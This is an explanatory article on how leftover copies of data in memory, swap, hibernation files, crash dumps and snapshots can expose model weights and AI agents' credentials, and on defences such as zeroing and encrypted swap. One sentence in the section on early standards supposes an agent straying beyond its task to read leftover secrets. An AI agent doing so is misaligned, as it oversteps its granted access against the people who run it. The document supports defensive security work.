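# How leftover data can expose AI model weights and agent credentials

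## How data outlives its use

Microsoft reported that hackers operating from China had used one of its signing keys to forge logins to customers' email. According to its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), they most probably got the key from a crash dump, a file that captures a program's memory when the program fails. Six months later, Microsoft added that it had not found a crash dump containing the key, though it still suspected that operational errors had let key material out of its secure environment.

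Crash dumps are one source of leftover data, meaning copies that remain after the task that created them has ended. Computers make such copies all the time, mostly to run faster or to help engineers find faults. The copies remain in memory that a program has released, in the disk space that an operating system uses when memory runs short, and in logs, caches and backups. Most are harmless, but a copy that contains a secret, such as model weights or an agent's credentials, can expose it.

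Model weights and credentials are especially important secrets at a company that builds or runs AI models. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run the model without any restrictions its developer put on it. Developers also keep checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, often with the state needed to resume training. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may act. It may be a few dozen characters long, while the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes.

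Credentials matter more now that companies run agents. These are AI models that act through tools such as a shell (a program that takes typed commands), a browser or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). An agent that has to update a code repository needs a credential to prove that it is allowed to. Developers usually run agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what the code or agent inside it can reach. An old access token left in the sandbox makes it less secure than its designer believes.

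### Where data goes

When a server starts a model, it copies the weights several times without removing the earlier copies. The weights begin as files on disk. The operating system reads them into main memory, where it commonly keeps recently read files in case a program needs to read them again. The program that runs the model then copies the weights into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic. The GPU copies them piece by piece into its caches and registers, which are small, fast stores on the chip.

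A credential is much smaller than a set of model weights but passes through more software. In *Understanding Data Lifetime via Whole System Simulation*, Chow, Pfaff and colleagues (2004) ran an entire computer inside a simulator that tagged sensitive bytes and followed them wherever the machine copied them. On its way from keyboard to screen, a password was held in several queues and appeared as keyboard codes, plain text and the window system's own codes. Different people wrote the drivers, operating system, libraries and application, and none of them can clear the copies held in the others' code.

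Decades ago, the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, wrote the *Object Reuse Guide* to explain one of its security requirements. The guide lists the places computer makers should check for leftover data, from processor registers and cache through main memory to disks and tapes. It also includes the registers of the floating-point coprocessor, a helper chip for arithmetic, because designers commonly forgot to clear registers that were new to a product or that programmers rarely used. Today's GPUs are also helper chips for arithmetic, and they have far more memory to clear.

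### Deleting and erasing

When a user deletes a file, the file system typically removes the entry that records where the contents are stored and marks the space as free, but leaves the contents in place. Similarly, when a program frees a block of main memory, the allocator (the code that hands out memory) typically marks the block as available without overwriting it. Overwriting takes time and doesn't benefit a program that has finished with the data, so designers of general-purpose systems have often left it out.

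Erasing data means destroying its contents. In memory, this is usually done by zeroing, which overwrites the old contents with zeros. In *A Guide to Understanding Data Remanence in Automated Information Systems*, written for the US military, Goldston (1991) warned that removing the pointers to a file generally leaves its contents within reach of ordinary diagnostic software, whereas a single overwrite puts them beyond its reach.

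A copy's data lifetime runs from when the copy is made until something overwrites or destroys it. Chow, Pfaff and colleagues (2005) measured it in three ways in *Shredding Your Garbage*. The ideal lifetime runs from when a program writes the data to when it last reads them, and can't be shortened without restructuring the program. The natural lifetime starts at the same point but lasts until a later user of the memory happens to overwrite the data. The secure deallocation lifetime falls between the two, ending when the system zeroes the memory as the program frees it.

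Suppose a program loads a token, uses it for the last time two seconds later and frees the memory after three seconds, and the machine overwrites that memory the next morning. The ideal lifetime is two seconds, the secure deallocation lifetime is three seconds, and the natural lifetime is the whole night. In the programs that Chow and colleagues studied, data left in memory until it was overwritten commonly lasted 10 to 100 times the ideal lifetime, and sometimes lasted days or weeks. Zeroing memory on release typically cut the lifetime to within 1.35 times the ideal and slowed most workloads by roughly 1%.

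Reusing memory does not reliably erase it, either. Linux kernel code often took a whole 4,096-byte page to hold one file name, and whatever had been there before survived in the rest of the page. Chow and colleagues call these leftover areas holes, and in some programs holes made up the vast majority of all allocated data. All of these figures describe one location in memory. If a secret has been copied to several locations, each copy lasts for a different length of time, and the secret stays exposed until the last one is erased.

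### When leftover data becomes a leak

Leftover data turns into a leak only when four conditions all hold:

1. Something makes a copy of the secret.
2. The copy survives after the task is over.
3. The copy lies in, or moves to, a place with weaker protection than the original had.
4. Someone who should not have the secret can read the copy there.

The oldest well-documented case meets all of the conditions. Between about 1969 and 1973, teams testing the security of shared computers found that the machines typically did not clear a user's working memory at the end of a session. According to the National Computer Security Center, the system then assigned that memory to the next user with the old contents still in it. The next user often found the data by accident, but a curious or malicious user could keep requesting memory and search through its contents. In Microsoft's case, the company's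 later update leaves even the first condition unconfirmed.

Since a leak needs all four conditions, a defence that reliably prevents one of them is enough. The surest defence is to avoid making the copy. Gutmann, in *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory* (1996), thought the easiest way to erase secrets from a disk was to keep them from ever reaching it. He recommended locking the memory that holds encryption keys so that the operating system does not move it to disk. Similarly, engineers can keep passwords out of logs, or have a separate service use a credential on an agent's behalf so that the agent never holds it. This approach fails when people overlook a copy. Chow and colleagues pointed out that a virtual machine monitor, the software that runs several simulated computers on one real one, can write a simulated computer's memory to disk, including the locked parts,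 without any program inside being able to tell.

Zeroing and short retention periods limit how long data survives, but they can fail in ways that programmers do not expect. Around 2004 it emerged that several common compilers, the tools that turn source code into runnable programs, were deleting the instruction to zero a buffer because the program never read the buffer again. According to Chow and colleagues, cryptographic libraries by experienced programmers had this flaw. A program that crashes also never reaches its clean-up code. Credentials, unlike model weights, have a second remedy, because their owner can revoke them or let them expire so that surviving copies no longer grant access.

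A copy can survive for years without doing harm if it stays behind the same protections as the original. That is the reason to keep dumps and backups inside the protected environment and to scan files before they leave it. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time, doesn't remove the copy. It makes a large copy very slow to move out, but is of very little use for protecting a forty-character token.

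Access controls, sandboxes and encryption all act on the last condition, who can read the copy. Confidential computing goes furthest, using hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated from the machine's operator while the data are in use. Encryption also shifts part of the problem to the decryption key, a small secret that some component must hold whenever it reads the data.

Leftover data exposes the secrets of earlier tasks and earlier users, including to people with less access, such as someone who can open a backup but cannot log in to the server. Old copies of a secret in current use hardly matter when an intruder controls the machine, because the intruder can take the live secret. Chow and colleagues concede that finding long-lived data is less obviously useful than finding a bug that lets attackers in. They argue that it is still useful because they expect some attackers to get in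 anyway, and the damage to then depend on how much data remains.

### Memory forensics

Much of what investigators know about leftover data in memory comes from memory forensics, the recovery and interpretation of evidence from memory images. A memory image is a copy of the memory of a process or machine, taken for analysis. Incident responders want one because memory holds information that may never reach a disk, such as running programs, open network connections and encryption keys. The software that captures the image needs memory of its own and may overwrite evidence. Interpreting the image takes longer than capturing it. An image is one long run of bytes, and analysts need tools built around the operating system's record layout to work out which bytes belonged to which program. Freed memory is harder to interpret because those records may already be gone.

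Searching an image for a known secret can miss copies of it. A plain text search would have missed some forms of the password that changed its encoding between keyboard and screen. In their 2005 work, Chow and colleagues avoided this problem by planting 20-byte stamps, each with a serial number and a checksum, and running a program that searched all of physical memory for them once a day. Counts from such an experiment are reliable, but failing to find a real secret in an image is only weak evidence that it isn't there.

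Memory forensics also requires a good deal of access. To capture all of a machine's memory, a person normally needs administrator rights, control of the host underneath a virtual machine, the hardware itself, or a file into which the machine has already written its memory. An ordinary program has none of these, and a sandbox is meant to keep it from getting them. So a forensic finding usually establishes the first two conditions, that a copy existed and that it survived. Separate evidence is needed to show that an outsider or an agent could have read it.

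### Early standards and studies

People who handled classified data knew about the problem by 1960, according to Goldston. At that time they worried about tapes and disks leaving a secure building. Shared computers added the risk that one user could read data another had left behind, and the Department of Defense (1985) wrote a rule against this into its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, the US standard for rating the security of commercial computers. The rule, called "object reuse", applies from class C2 upward on a scale from D (minimal protection) to A (verified protection). Whoever receives reused storage must not be able to obtain any information that an earlier user's actions produced, even in encrypted form.

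The rule doesn't prescribe a method, so a system can clear storage when a user releases it or just before the next user gets it. The National Computer Security Center noted that waiting may leave full contents in the pool of free storage for a long time, so the system has to guard the pool. A system can also skip the clearing and let each new owner read only what that owner has written, which breaks the fourth condition but not the second. The rule concerns storage passing from one user to the next, so it has little bearing on a copy that the system itself writes into a log.

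The term "data remanence" now covers any survival of data in memory or storage after deletion or loss of power. Goldston's 1991 guide defined it more narrowly, as the physical trace that remains after some kind of erasure. The guide distinguished a keyboard attack, in which someone scavenges for data through the system's own software, from a laboratory attack on the storage medium. "Clearing" protects against keyboard attacks and is enough while the equipment stays in its secure setting. Equipment that leaves that setting needs "purging", which must withstand laboratory attacks. A thief seeking model weights on a rented server, or an agent straying beyond its task, works through the system's software, so clearing is the more relevant standard for most of the risks in either case.

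Gutmann made the laboratory attack famous. He explained that a disk head does not reset the magnetic surface perfectly, so a one written over a zero reads back as something like 0.95 and a one written over a one as 1.05. Normal electronics treat both as a one, but more precise instruments can tell them apart. He argued largely from other researchers' microscope images of magnetic tracks, and he suspected that official guidance might deliberately understate the difficulty of erasure to mislead foreign intelligence services. He proposed 35 overwrites, made up of 27 fixed patterns with four random passes before them and four after. The patterns cover several ways of encoding data, most of them already old at the time, though many people took the sequence as a recipe for every disk. For the newest drives of 1996, he expected random data to do about as well as anything could.

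Chips also retain traces of data. *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices* (Gutmann, 2001) described how a memory cell changes when it holds the same value for a long time. Gutmann cited a security module for processing PINs, built with 1980s chips, whose master keys were still almost intact when someone switched it back on. He advised against leaving a secret in the same memory cells for more than a few minutes. He also expected recovering data this way to become harder as components shrank.

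Gutmann's warning about flash storage has held up better. Flash wears out with use, so the software that manages it spreads writes across the drive, and an attempt to overwrite a file puts the new data somewhere else. Overwriting a file 10 to 100 times may produce that many more copies, while the original remains until the drive reclaims its space. These are ordinary, complete copies that can be read without a microscope. Gutmann saw no general solution, because the software is designed to spread the wear.

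*Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) revised for the US standards agency NIST, now defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort" rather than absolutely impossible. One method it covers is cryptographic erase, in which the owner stores only encrypted data and later destroys the key. This suits flash storage well because the owner does not need to know where the drive has put the copies.

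## Secrets left in main memory

In 2004, Chow and colleagues typed a password into the Yahoo Mail login page on a simulated Linux machine, closed the Mozilla browser, logged out and looked for copies of the password. It remained in memory the browser had used for text, in the window system's queue of keystrokes, and in several buffers belonging to the kernel, the core of the operating system. One of the kernel's copies came from a security feature, Linux's random number generator, which collected keystrokes as a source of unpredictability and kept them in readable form in a 256-entry queue. New entries would overwrite them within seconds or minutes on a busy machine, but they could last for days on a suspended one.

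### One password, many copies

In a second experiment, Apache, a widely used web server, received a password over the network and passed it to a small Perl script. The kernel put the incoming packet in a buffer. Apache copied it into its own buffer, and the module that runs scripts copied it onto the stack, the memory used for function calls in progress. Apache then wrote the request to an output buffer, and the kernel held it in a pipe, a channel between two programs. Perl read it into a file buffer, copied it into a string and, while splitting up the form, copied it into another string. All eight copies still held the full password in plain text after the server had finished with the request. The script didn't use the password, and one that checked it would almost certainly have made more copies.

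The copies of the password disappear at different times. Apache reuses the same stack memory for each request, so on a busy site the next visitor's data soon overwrites the password there. Perl's file buffer holds 4 kilobytes, far more than a login form usually fills, and keeps the password at least until the script ends. Chow and colleagues could give no limit for the packet buffer, because the kernel didn't clear it on release and the time until something else overwrote it depended on the activity of the whole machine.

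Programs make many copies of text because programming languages hide memory management from the programmer. Mozilla copied a string into newly allocated memory just to compare it with another. In Perl, and in the Lisp language inside the text editor Emacs, programmers have no obvious way to tell that a string has been moved or copied. When Chow and colleagues typed an administrator's password into a command line running inside Emacs, the editor stored it as one whole string and as a separate string for each character, and also kept copies on the stack and in a list of the last 100 keystrokes. According to the developer documentation, programmers could erase the password by overwriting the string, but this would have left the other copies in place.

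Some of the copies were easy to remove. Chow and colleagues changed Mozilla to overwrite strings with zeros when it destroyed them, which halved the amount of password data left in the browser's memory without a noticeable slowdown. The remaining data came from places where Mozilla's programmers had copied text out of the string type by hand. Adding two lines of code to Emacs erased the abandoned strings and the used keystrokes. These programs are more than twenty years old and their buffers have surely changed, but a token sent to a web service today still passes through a kernel, a server and a language runtime that different people wrote.

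### How long the copies last

The 2004 experiments covered short periods of activity. For their 2005 study, Chow and colleagues planted their numbered stamps on three machines that they and their coworkers used every day. On Linux, the program filled 64 megabytes with stamps, released the memory and ended. Immediately afterwards, each machine still held 2 to 4 megabytes of stamps. After 14 days, between 23 kilobytes and 3 megabytes remained. The machine with the least was a Linux server. The researchers expected its last stamps to vanish quickly, but after another 14 days it still held about 7 kilobytes. Most of the remaining stamps were in gaps left when the kernel divides a page of memory into equal blocks that don't quite fill it. Seven kilobytes is enough for more than 100 access tokens of 40 characters each, though it is a negligible part of a set of model weights.

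Chow and colleagues also recorded every read, write and release of memory in individual programs. The table gives average times in seconds, counted from when the program first wrote the data.

| Program | Until last use | Until the program frees the memory | Until something overwrites it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla (web browser) | 11 | 21 | 40 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 5 | 10 | 34 |
| sshd (remote login server) | under 1 | under 1 | 5 |
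| ls (lists files) | 1 | 2 | 65 |

The last column understates the problem because it includes only memory that was overwritten during the test. Mozilla freed 94 megabytes that it had written to, and 14 megabytes of that were still intact when the 23-minute run ended. The browser and the email program also kept data for about twice as long as they needed it, in case they had to redraw a page or return to an earlier one, so zeroing memory on release helps less with such programs.

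### Garbage-collected memory

A C program frees its own memory, but in Java and many other languages, a garbage collector reclaims memory from objects the program can no longer reach. This prevents many bugs, but it also leaves the programmer without a way to clear a secret. Include Security's *Immutable Strings in Java* (2025) points out that once a Java program has put a secret into a string, the language offers no way to overwrite it. The firm studied Java and the related language Kotlin, and expects the same weakness in others such as Python, which is used to write much AI software.

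Garbage collection can also create extra copies of a secret. HotSpot, the standard virtual machine for Java programs, creates objects in one area of memory and moves those that stay in use to other areas. It moves an object by copying it and, for speed, doesn't erase the original. The program can then reach only the new copy, so overwriting a key there doesn't erase the original.

Pridgen, Garfinkel and Wallach (2017), in *Present but unreachable*, measured how many secrets this leaves behind. Their Java program opened thousands of encrypted web connections to a server modified to record the keys. Each connection had its own keys, which neither side needed after the connection closed. The researchers then searched an image of the Java machine's memory for the recorded keys. With the simplest of their test clients and a 512-megabyte heap (the memory that Java manages for objects), they found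 keys for 9% of 5,000 connections. With a 16-gigabyte heap, they found keys for 30% of 30,000 connections. Most of the keys appeared several times. With a larger heap, the collector needs to reuse memory less often, which makes Java faster but also preserves old secrets for longer.

Pridgen and colleagues then changed HotSpot to zero dead objects and the old copies of objects it had moved. In tests with a 4-gigabyte heap, this cut the number of keys left after a collection by roughly 70 to 80%. Most of the remaining keys were in the area for long-lived objects, which the collector clears less often. To clear the heap fully, they had to force four collections in a row with one of HotSpot's collectors and two with another. They also added clearing code to Java's encryption libraries, but in most tests the number of surviving keys rose slightly. They weren't sure why but suspected the compiler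 might have removed the new code.

The overhead was far above the 1% that Chow and colleagues reported for most of their workloads. With the newer collector, it was 21% for a stock-trading application and 200% for a text-search program. Measurements from programs that free their own memory are therefore a poor guide to the overhead of clearing memory in Java.

### Memory without power

While setting up their 2005 experiment, Chow and colleagues found that some of their stamps had survived a reboot. Restarting without cutting the power left most of the memory intact. Some laptops kept many stamps even after being switched off for 30 seconds.

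In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) investigated why data remains in main memory after the power goes off. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the computer renews it many times a second. Manufacturers choose an interval between renewals short enough to make errors extremely rare, so most cells can hold their charge for much longer. When the power goes off, each cell drifts towards a resting value of one or zero that depends on its wiring.

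The researchers filled the memory of six computers, built between 1999 and 2007, with a known pattern, cut the power and later counted how many bits had changed. At normal operating temperatures of about 25 to 44 °C, the memory that faded fastest lost everything in roughly 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took 35 seconds on average. They repeated the test on four machines with the chips cooled to about −50 °C. In the table below, an error rate of 50% means complete loss, because random guessing would also get half the bits right.

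| Computer and memory type | Time without power | Wrong bits at operating temperature | Wrong bits at −50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell, 1999, SDRAM | 5 minutes | 50% | 0.000095% |
| Toshiba, 2001, DDR | 10 minutes | 50% | 0.000036% |
| Dell, 2003, DDR | 6 minutes | 42% | 0.00144% |
| IBM, 2006, DDR2 | 80 seconds | 50% | 0.18% |

In liquid nitrogen, at about −196 °C, a module from the oldest machine lost only 0.17% of its data in an hour.

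This undermined disk encryption, which people rely on when a laptop goes missing, because the software has to keep the decryption key in memory while the disk is in use. Halderman and colleagues recovered keys from all five products they reported testing: BitLocker on Windows, FileVault on the Mac, TrueCrypt, and the Linux systems dm-crypt and Loop-AES. Locking the screen or putting the laptop to sleep gave no protection. In its default mode, BitLocker was vulnerable even on a computer that had been off for a long time, because it loaded the keys at startup before anyone entered a password. To counter the slow changes in memory cells that Gutmann had described, Loop-AES kept an inverted copy of each key and regularly swapped the two. This second copy made the keys easier to identify and repair.

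For most of these products, the owner could prevent the attack by switching the computer off completely and guarding it for a minute or so. Some computers clear their memory at startup, but an attacker can get around this by moving the memory chips to a computer that doesn't.

Retention times measured in 2008 don't apply to current servers. Halderman and colleagues tested nothing newer than DDR2, which is now several generations old. They saw denser chips lose data faster, but also noted that manufacturers want longer retention because it saves power. Many later memory controllers scramble data before storing it, but they do this for electrical reasons, and scrambling is much weaker than encryption. Some processors can now encrypt main memory. Halderman and colleagues expected such encryption to stop their attack as long as the key disappears at a reset or loss of power. It does little against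 a program that reads leftover data on a running machine, because the processor decrypts whatever the program has permission to read.

### Clearing code that compilers delete

The simplest software defence is for a program to zero a buffer when it has finished with a secret. Chow and colleagues noted in 2004 that compilers often deleted this step. The deletion comes from dead store elimination, an optimization that removes any write to memory that can't affect the program's result, including zeroing a buffer just before freeing it. The rules of C permit this because they don't count the contents of unreachable memory as part of what a program does. *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) found that many developers still had no reliable way to prevent it.

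Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that no general procedure can decide whether a compiler has introduced a new leak by removing such writes, although checking that the program still gives the same results is comparatively easy. They proposed an approximate method that is always safe but keeps some writes it could have removed.

Windows and OpenBSD supply clearing functions that their compilers do not remove, and Yang and colleagues rated both effective. The 2011 version of the C standard added an optional portable equivalent, but as of 2017 no major C library supported it. Many projects therefore wrote their own function and tried to keep the compiler from recognizing what it did. Some put it in a separate file, which fails if the build tools optimize all the files together.

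Of eleven well-known security projects, only Bitcoin, OpenSSH and OpenSSL consistently used a memory-clearing function that worked. The functions in NSS, OpenVPN, Kerberos and Libsodium could fail under some conditions. Tarsnap, Libgcrypt, Crypto++ and Tor had working functions but didn't use them everywhere. In Tarsnap, a backup program, the compiler removed eleven clearing operations, ten of which covered sensitive data. The problem also affected the GNU C Library, on which most Linux programs depend. A report in the library's bug tracker on Sourceware describes a function that clears a secret key in the ordinary way, which a compiler can remove, next to a comment explaining that the key must not stay in memory.

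A good clearing function slows a program very little. Yang and colleagues also built a compiler that keeps any write that looks like an attempt to clear data, and found almost no slowdown. But a clearing function erases only the buffer that the programmer names. Earlier copies survive, as do any that the compiler has placed on the stack or in processor registers. The developers of musl, another C library, dealt with this by running their password-hashing code a second time on a dummy password, which overwrites what the real one left behind but doubles the work.

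### Clearing memory on release

In 2005, Chow and colleagues built automatic memory clearing into Linux to protect secrets that programmers forget to erase. Their modified C library zeroed heap memory as soon as a program freed it. For the stack, they tried clearing after every function call and clearing the unused part every five seconds. They also changed the kernel to clear its network and keyboard buffers after use, and to zero the pages of finished programs within about five seconds. They cleared at several levels because the kernel can't detect when a running program has finished with a piece of its heap, and a program can't clear its own memory after it crashes.

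| What the system cleared | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Heap memory, on release | under 7% in every test |
| Stack, every five seconds, with kernel clearing | under 2% |
| Stack, after every function call | generally 10 to 40% |
| Kernel memory, during a large software build | about 1% |

When the researchers repeated the Apache and Emacs experiments, the modified kernel removed every readable copy of the password once the programs had ended.

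Leftover data is harder to clear from the memory of long-running programs. In some tests, the program freed less than 10% of the memory it had requested, and the kernel can't clear the rest until the program ends. Many programs also take a large block of memory from the kernel and divide it up themselves, so the kernel isn't notified when they finish with a piece. A server that keeps a model loaded for weeks may have both problems.

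Another gap in the design is that the modified kernel didn't clear data that came from files. Chow and colleagues reasoned that such data was already on disk indefinitely, but their prototype didn't account for encrypted disks. If a company encrypts its weights on disk, the decrypted copy that the operating system keeps in memory after reading the file is less well protected than the file itself.

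Operating systems have adopted parts of this approach. Windows was already zeroing pages that programs had freed during idle time in 2005, so Chow and colleagues had to plant their stamps in its kernel memory instead. Linux now has an optional setting that clears memory on release. Without it, Linux generally clears a page only before giving it to another program. This prevents the next program from reading the old contents, but leaves them in memory until then.

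### Keeping secrets out of swap and dumps

Locking memory so that it stays off the disk, as Gutmann recommended for encryption keys, has little effect on speed, but it leaves less memory for other programs. Locking can also fail. Chow and colleagues noted in 2004 that some versions of Windows treated locks as only advisory. Hibernation, which saves all of memory to disk before the power goes off, ignored locks altogether. A program could usually ask for a warning before hibernation and clear its secrets in time, but most didn't. A program can also lock only its own pages, and the kernel's keyboard and network buffers may hold another copy of a password it has locked.

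A tool called Scrash lets developers receive crash dumps without users' secrets. It works out which data is sensitive from notes that programmers add to their code, so it depends on somebody marking the sensitive data first.

### Language support

A language runtime can reach places that an ordinary program can't, including registers, the stack and the garbage collector's old copies. Version 1.26 of the Go programming language added an experimental package named "secret." The programmer passes it a function that works with sensitive data. According to Go's documentation for *secret* (2026), the package erases the function's registers and stack before the rest of the program continues, even if the function fails partway through. It also erases heap memory, but only after the program has dropped every reference to it and the garbage collector has detected this, and the program doesn't control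 when that happens.

Garbage collection may take longer, and the program needs extra memory to track what to erase. If the function adds an item to a list and Go has to move the list to a larger space, Go later erases the whole new space, not just the secret part. The package doesn't protect global variables, and it works only on Linux with two common types of processor. On any other system the function runs normally but Go erases nothing, so a developer who tests on Linux and deploys elsewhere loses the protection without an error message. As of August 2026, developers still had to switch the package on when building a program, and Go didn't promise to keep it compatible with later versions.

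Researchers have tried more thorough designs. CleanOS, a modified version of Android, encrypts sensitive objects while they are idle and fetches the key from a server when the program needs them. Pridgen and colleagues considered CleanOS the most effective solution for languages of this type, but disliked its dependence on an outside server. For Java, they suggested a separate area of memory for secrets, which the virtual machine would clear as soon as the program finished with them. This would require changing many existing libraries.

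### What someone who reads memory can gain

An obvious objection to this work is that anyone who can read a machine's memory has already compromised the machine. Mendel Rosenblum, one of Chow's co-authors, partly agreed, saying in a 2004 news report, *TaintBochs testing highlights the persistence of OS memory*, that there were plenty of better ways to steal sensitive information.

Zeroing memory can't protect secrets that are still in use, such as a key that a web server is about to use again. Those secrets need other protection. For example, *Lixom* (Hornetz, Gerlach and Schwarz, 2025) proposes keeping encryption keys in memory that the processor can execute but that software can't read.

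The objection doesn't hold for secrets that are no longer in use. The Java program that Pridgen and colleagues tested had at most 192 connections open at once, yet its memory held keys for about 9,000. An intruder who broke in at the end could have used those keys to decrypt any recorded traffic from the earlier connections. Many encrypted connections use temporary keys so that a later break-in doesn't expose past traffic, but this protection, called forward secrecy, fails if the keys are still in memory.

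Many bugs let an attacker read some of a machine's memory without being able to read all of it or control the machine, which the objection also overlooks. Chow and colleagues pointed to 35 bugs in Linux and OpenBSD that let ordinary programs read sensitive data from the kernel, and to flaws in Mozilla and Firefox that let a malicious website read parts of the browser's heap. For a time, Linux wrote up to about 4 kilobytes of arbitrary kernel memory to disk whenever somebody created a directory on a common type of file system. Anyone who later obtained the disk could read that data without ever having had access to the running machine.

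Leftover data made a limited bug much worse in OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to remote machines. According to Yang and colleagues, the bug disclosed memory, and the code meant to clear secrets from that memory hadn't worked. A malicious server could therefore read a user's private keys if the user simply connected to it. OpenSSH's developers fixed the flaw in January 2016. By contrast, none of the clearing problems that Yang and colleagues reported to eight of their eleven projects received an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, because an attacker would have needed a separate bug to exploit them.

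The value of an old copy depends on the secret. An access token that expired an hour after use is worthless to someone who finds it the next day, while a password may work for years. Model weights stay valuable as long as the model is worth running, but a thief needs nearly all of them, so the scattered kilobytes that Chow and colleagues found after two weeks would be of no use. For weights, the main danger in memory is a large copy whose space the system hasn't yet begun to reuse, such as a recently read file. A credential is short enough to survive whole in a small part of a single page that hasn't been overwritten.

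## Memory copied to disk: swap, hibernation, snapshots and backups

Main memory usually loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but operating systems often copy parts of it to disk, where the data can last for years. When memory runs short, they move some of its contents to disk space called swap. In *Encrypting Virtual Memory*, Provos (2000) reported searching the swap partitions of several machines at his research centre. He found login passwords, pass phrases for the encryption program PGP, keys for logging in to other machines, emails and histories of typed commands. To his surprise, the passwords included some of his own that he hadn't used for months. He gave no counts, so his search shows that secrets reach swap but not how often.

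### How memory reaches the disk

Linux tries to keep some pages of memory free. In *Tuning Linux Swap for Kubernetes*, Kubernetes (2025), an open-source project whose software schedules programs across many machines, describes what Linux does when free memory runs low:

1. Free memory falls below a first threshold, and a background process starts looking for pages to reclaim, mainly those that no program has used recently.
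2. If a page holds an unchanged copy of part of a file, the kernel discards it, because it can read the file again later. If a program has changed the page, the kernel first writes the changes back to the file.
3. If a page holds a program's private data, such as its heap or stack, there is no file to return it to. The kernel writes the page to swap and reuses the memory.
4. The process stops when enough memory is free. If free memory keeps falling instead, programs that ask for more have to wait, and the kernel may end up killing one of them.

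When a program next needs a page that the kernel has moved to swap, the kernel reads it back from disk.

A password or token that a program is working with counts as private data, so it can go to swap. Model weights can also go to swap if the program copies them into a buffer of its own. If the program instead maps the weights file directly into memory, the kernel can discard the pages without writing them to swap.

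The copy in swap can survive a reboot because a disk keeps its contents without power. When the program ends, the system marks its swap space as free but doesn't normally erase it. Provos wrote that a swap partition could retain data for months or years, depending on how the machine was used. Swap can also undermine file encryption, because a program has to decrypt a file to work with it, and the kernel may then write the decrypted text to an unencrypted swap partition.

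Administrators can set Linux's "swappiness" to zero so that it discards file pages before swapping private data, but this doesn't rule out swapping. In the Kubernetes project's tests on a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory, the kernel still wrote private data to disk at this setting when memory was under heavy pressure.

### Encrypting swap

Provos considered several remedies before settling on encryption. He couldn't disable swap because some programs needed more memory than the machine had. Overwriting each page on disk after its release would have added many slow writes, often to space the system was about to reuse, because most pages in his desktop session stayed in swap for only a few minutes. It would also have failed if a thief took the disk or cut the power before the overwrite. Putting swap on an ordinary encrypted file system would have left a permanent key that could still decrypt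 old data after a restart.

His design encrypts each page on its way to disk, using random keys that exist only in memory. He divided swap into sections of 512 kilobytes and gave each section its own 128-bit key and a count of the pages in use. The system creates the key when it first writes to the section, adds one to the count for every page it encrypts and subtracts one for every page it frees. When the count reaches zero, the system deletes the key, which makes everything left in the section unreadable with no need to overwrite it. The keys for 256 megabytes of swap took up only 14 kilobytes of memory.

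The 128 pages in a section share one key, so one page of a long-running program can preserve the key to 127 pages that other programs have finished with. Provos planned to set an expiry time on the key as soon as the system freed the first page in a section, and then to re-encrypt the remaining pages with a new key. He hadn't yet built the re-encryption step in 2000, so his system guaranteed only that the data would become unreadable when the machine shut down.

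Provos measured how much swap encryption slowed a 333 MHz computer with 128 megabytes of memory. A test program that wrote and then read 200 megabytes took about 14% longer with encryption. A version that only wrote took 26 to 36% longer because the system needed extra memory for the encrypted copies, so it swapped more. Provos also timed a program that enlarged and rotated an image. This program needed more memory at higher magnifications.

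| Magnification | Time without encryption | Time with encryption | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 49 seconds | 49 seconds | none |
| 2.35 | 145 seconds | 147 seconds | 1% |
| 2.40 | 169 seconds | 180 seconds | 7% |
| 2.50 | 179 seconds | 276 seconds | 54% |

Provos judged the overhead of encrypting swap tolerable, although it rose steeply at the highest magnification. He used the Rijndael cipher, which later became the US encryption standard AES. Most current processors have special instructions for AES, so encryption should slow swapping much less today.

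OpenBSD, the operating system for which Provos wrote his software, now encrypts swap by default, as does macOS. Windows can encrypt its page file, its name for swap, but does not do so by default. BitLocker also covers the page file if it encrypts the whole system drive, and recent versions of Windows turn on drive encryption automatically on many PCs. Many Linux distributions encrypt swap only if the user chooses disk encryption during installation, while Fedora normally keeps its swap in a compressed area of main memory. Whole-drive encryption protects data on a stolen disk, but it relies on a lasting key, so anyone who can unlock the drive can still read old swap data.

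### Hibernation

Hibernation saves all of memory so that the computer can resume where it stopped, whereas swap holds only the pages that the kernel has moved out of memory. A hibernation file can also hold data in active use, the kernel's own buffers and the keys to encrypted disks.

Hibernation conflicts with Provos's design, which depends on losing the swap keys when the power goes off. A hibernating machine needs those keys again when it wakes, so it has to save them somewhere. Sleep mode has a similar problem, as Provos (2001) acknowledged on a mailing list, because a suspended laptop still has all the valid keys in memory. To protect a hibernation file, the system has to encrypt it with a key that isn't stored in readable form on the same disk, such as one that it derives from a password at startup.

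Even an ordinary shutdown may involve partial hibernation. Windows fast startup, which is on by default on many PCs, closes the user's programs but saves the kernel's memory to the hibernation file. Chow and colleagues found copies of passwords in the Linux kernel's keyboard and network buffers. If the Windows kernel holds similar copies at shutdown, fast startup could write them to disk.

### Virtual machine snapshots

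A full snapshot of a virtual machine records its memory, the state of its processor and usually its disk at one moment. Administrators take snapshots so they can go back if an update fails. A snapshot stores every secret in memory at the time, including any leftover copies the system hasn't yet overwritten. Erasing a secret from the running machine afterwards doesn't change the snapshot, so the secret lasts until someone deletes the snapshot and all its copies.

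Cloud services also use snapshots to start machines quickly. A service that runs code for agents can start one virtual machine, load the software that every agent needs, take a snapshot and create each new sandbox from it. But if the first machine had an access token in memory when the service took the snapshot, every sandbox gets a copy of the token. The service can avoid this by taking the snapshot before it gives the machine any credentials.

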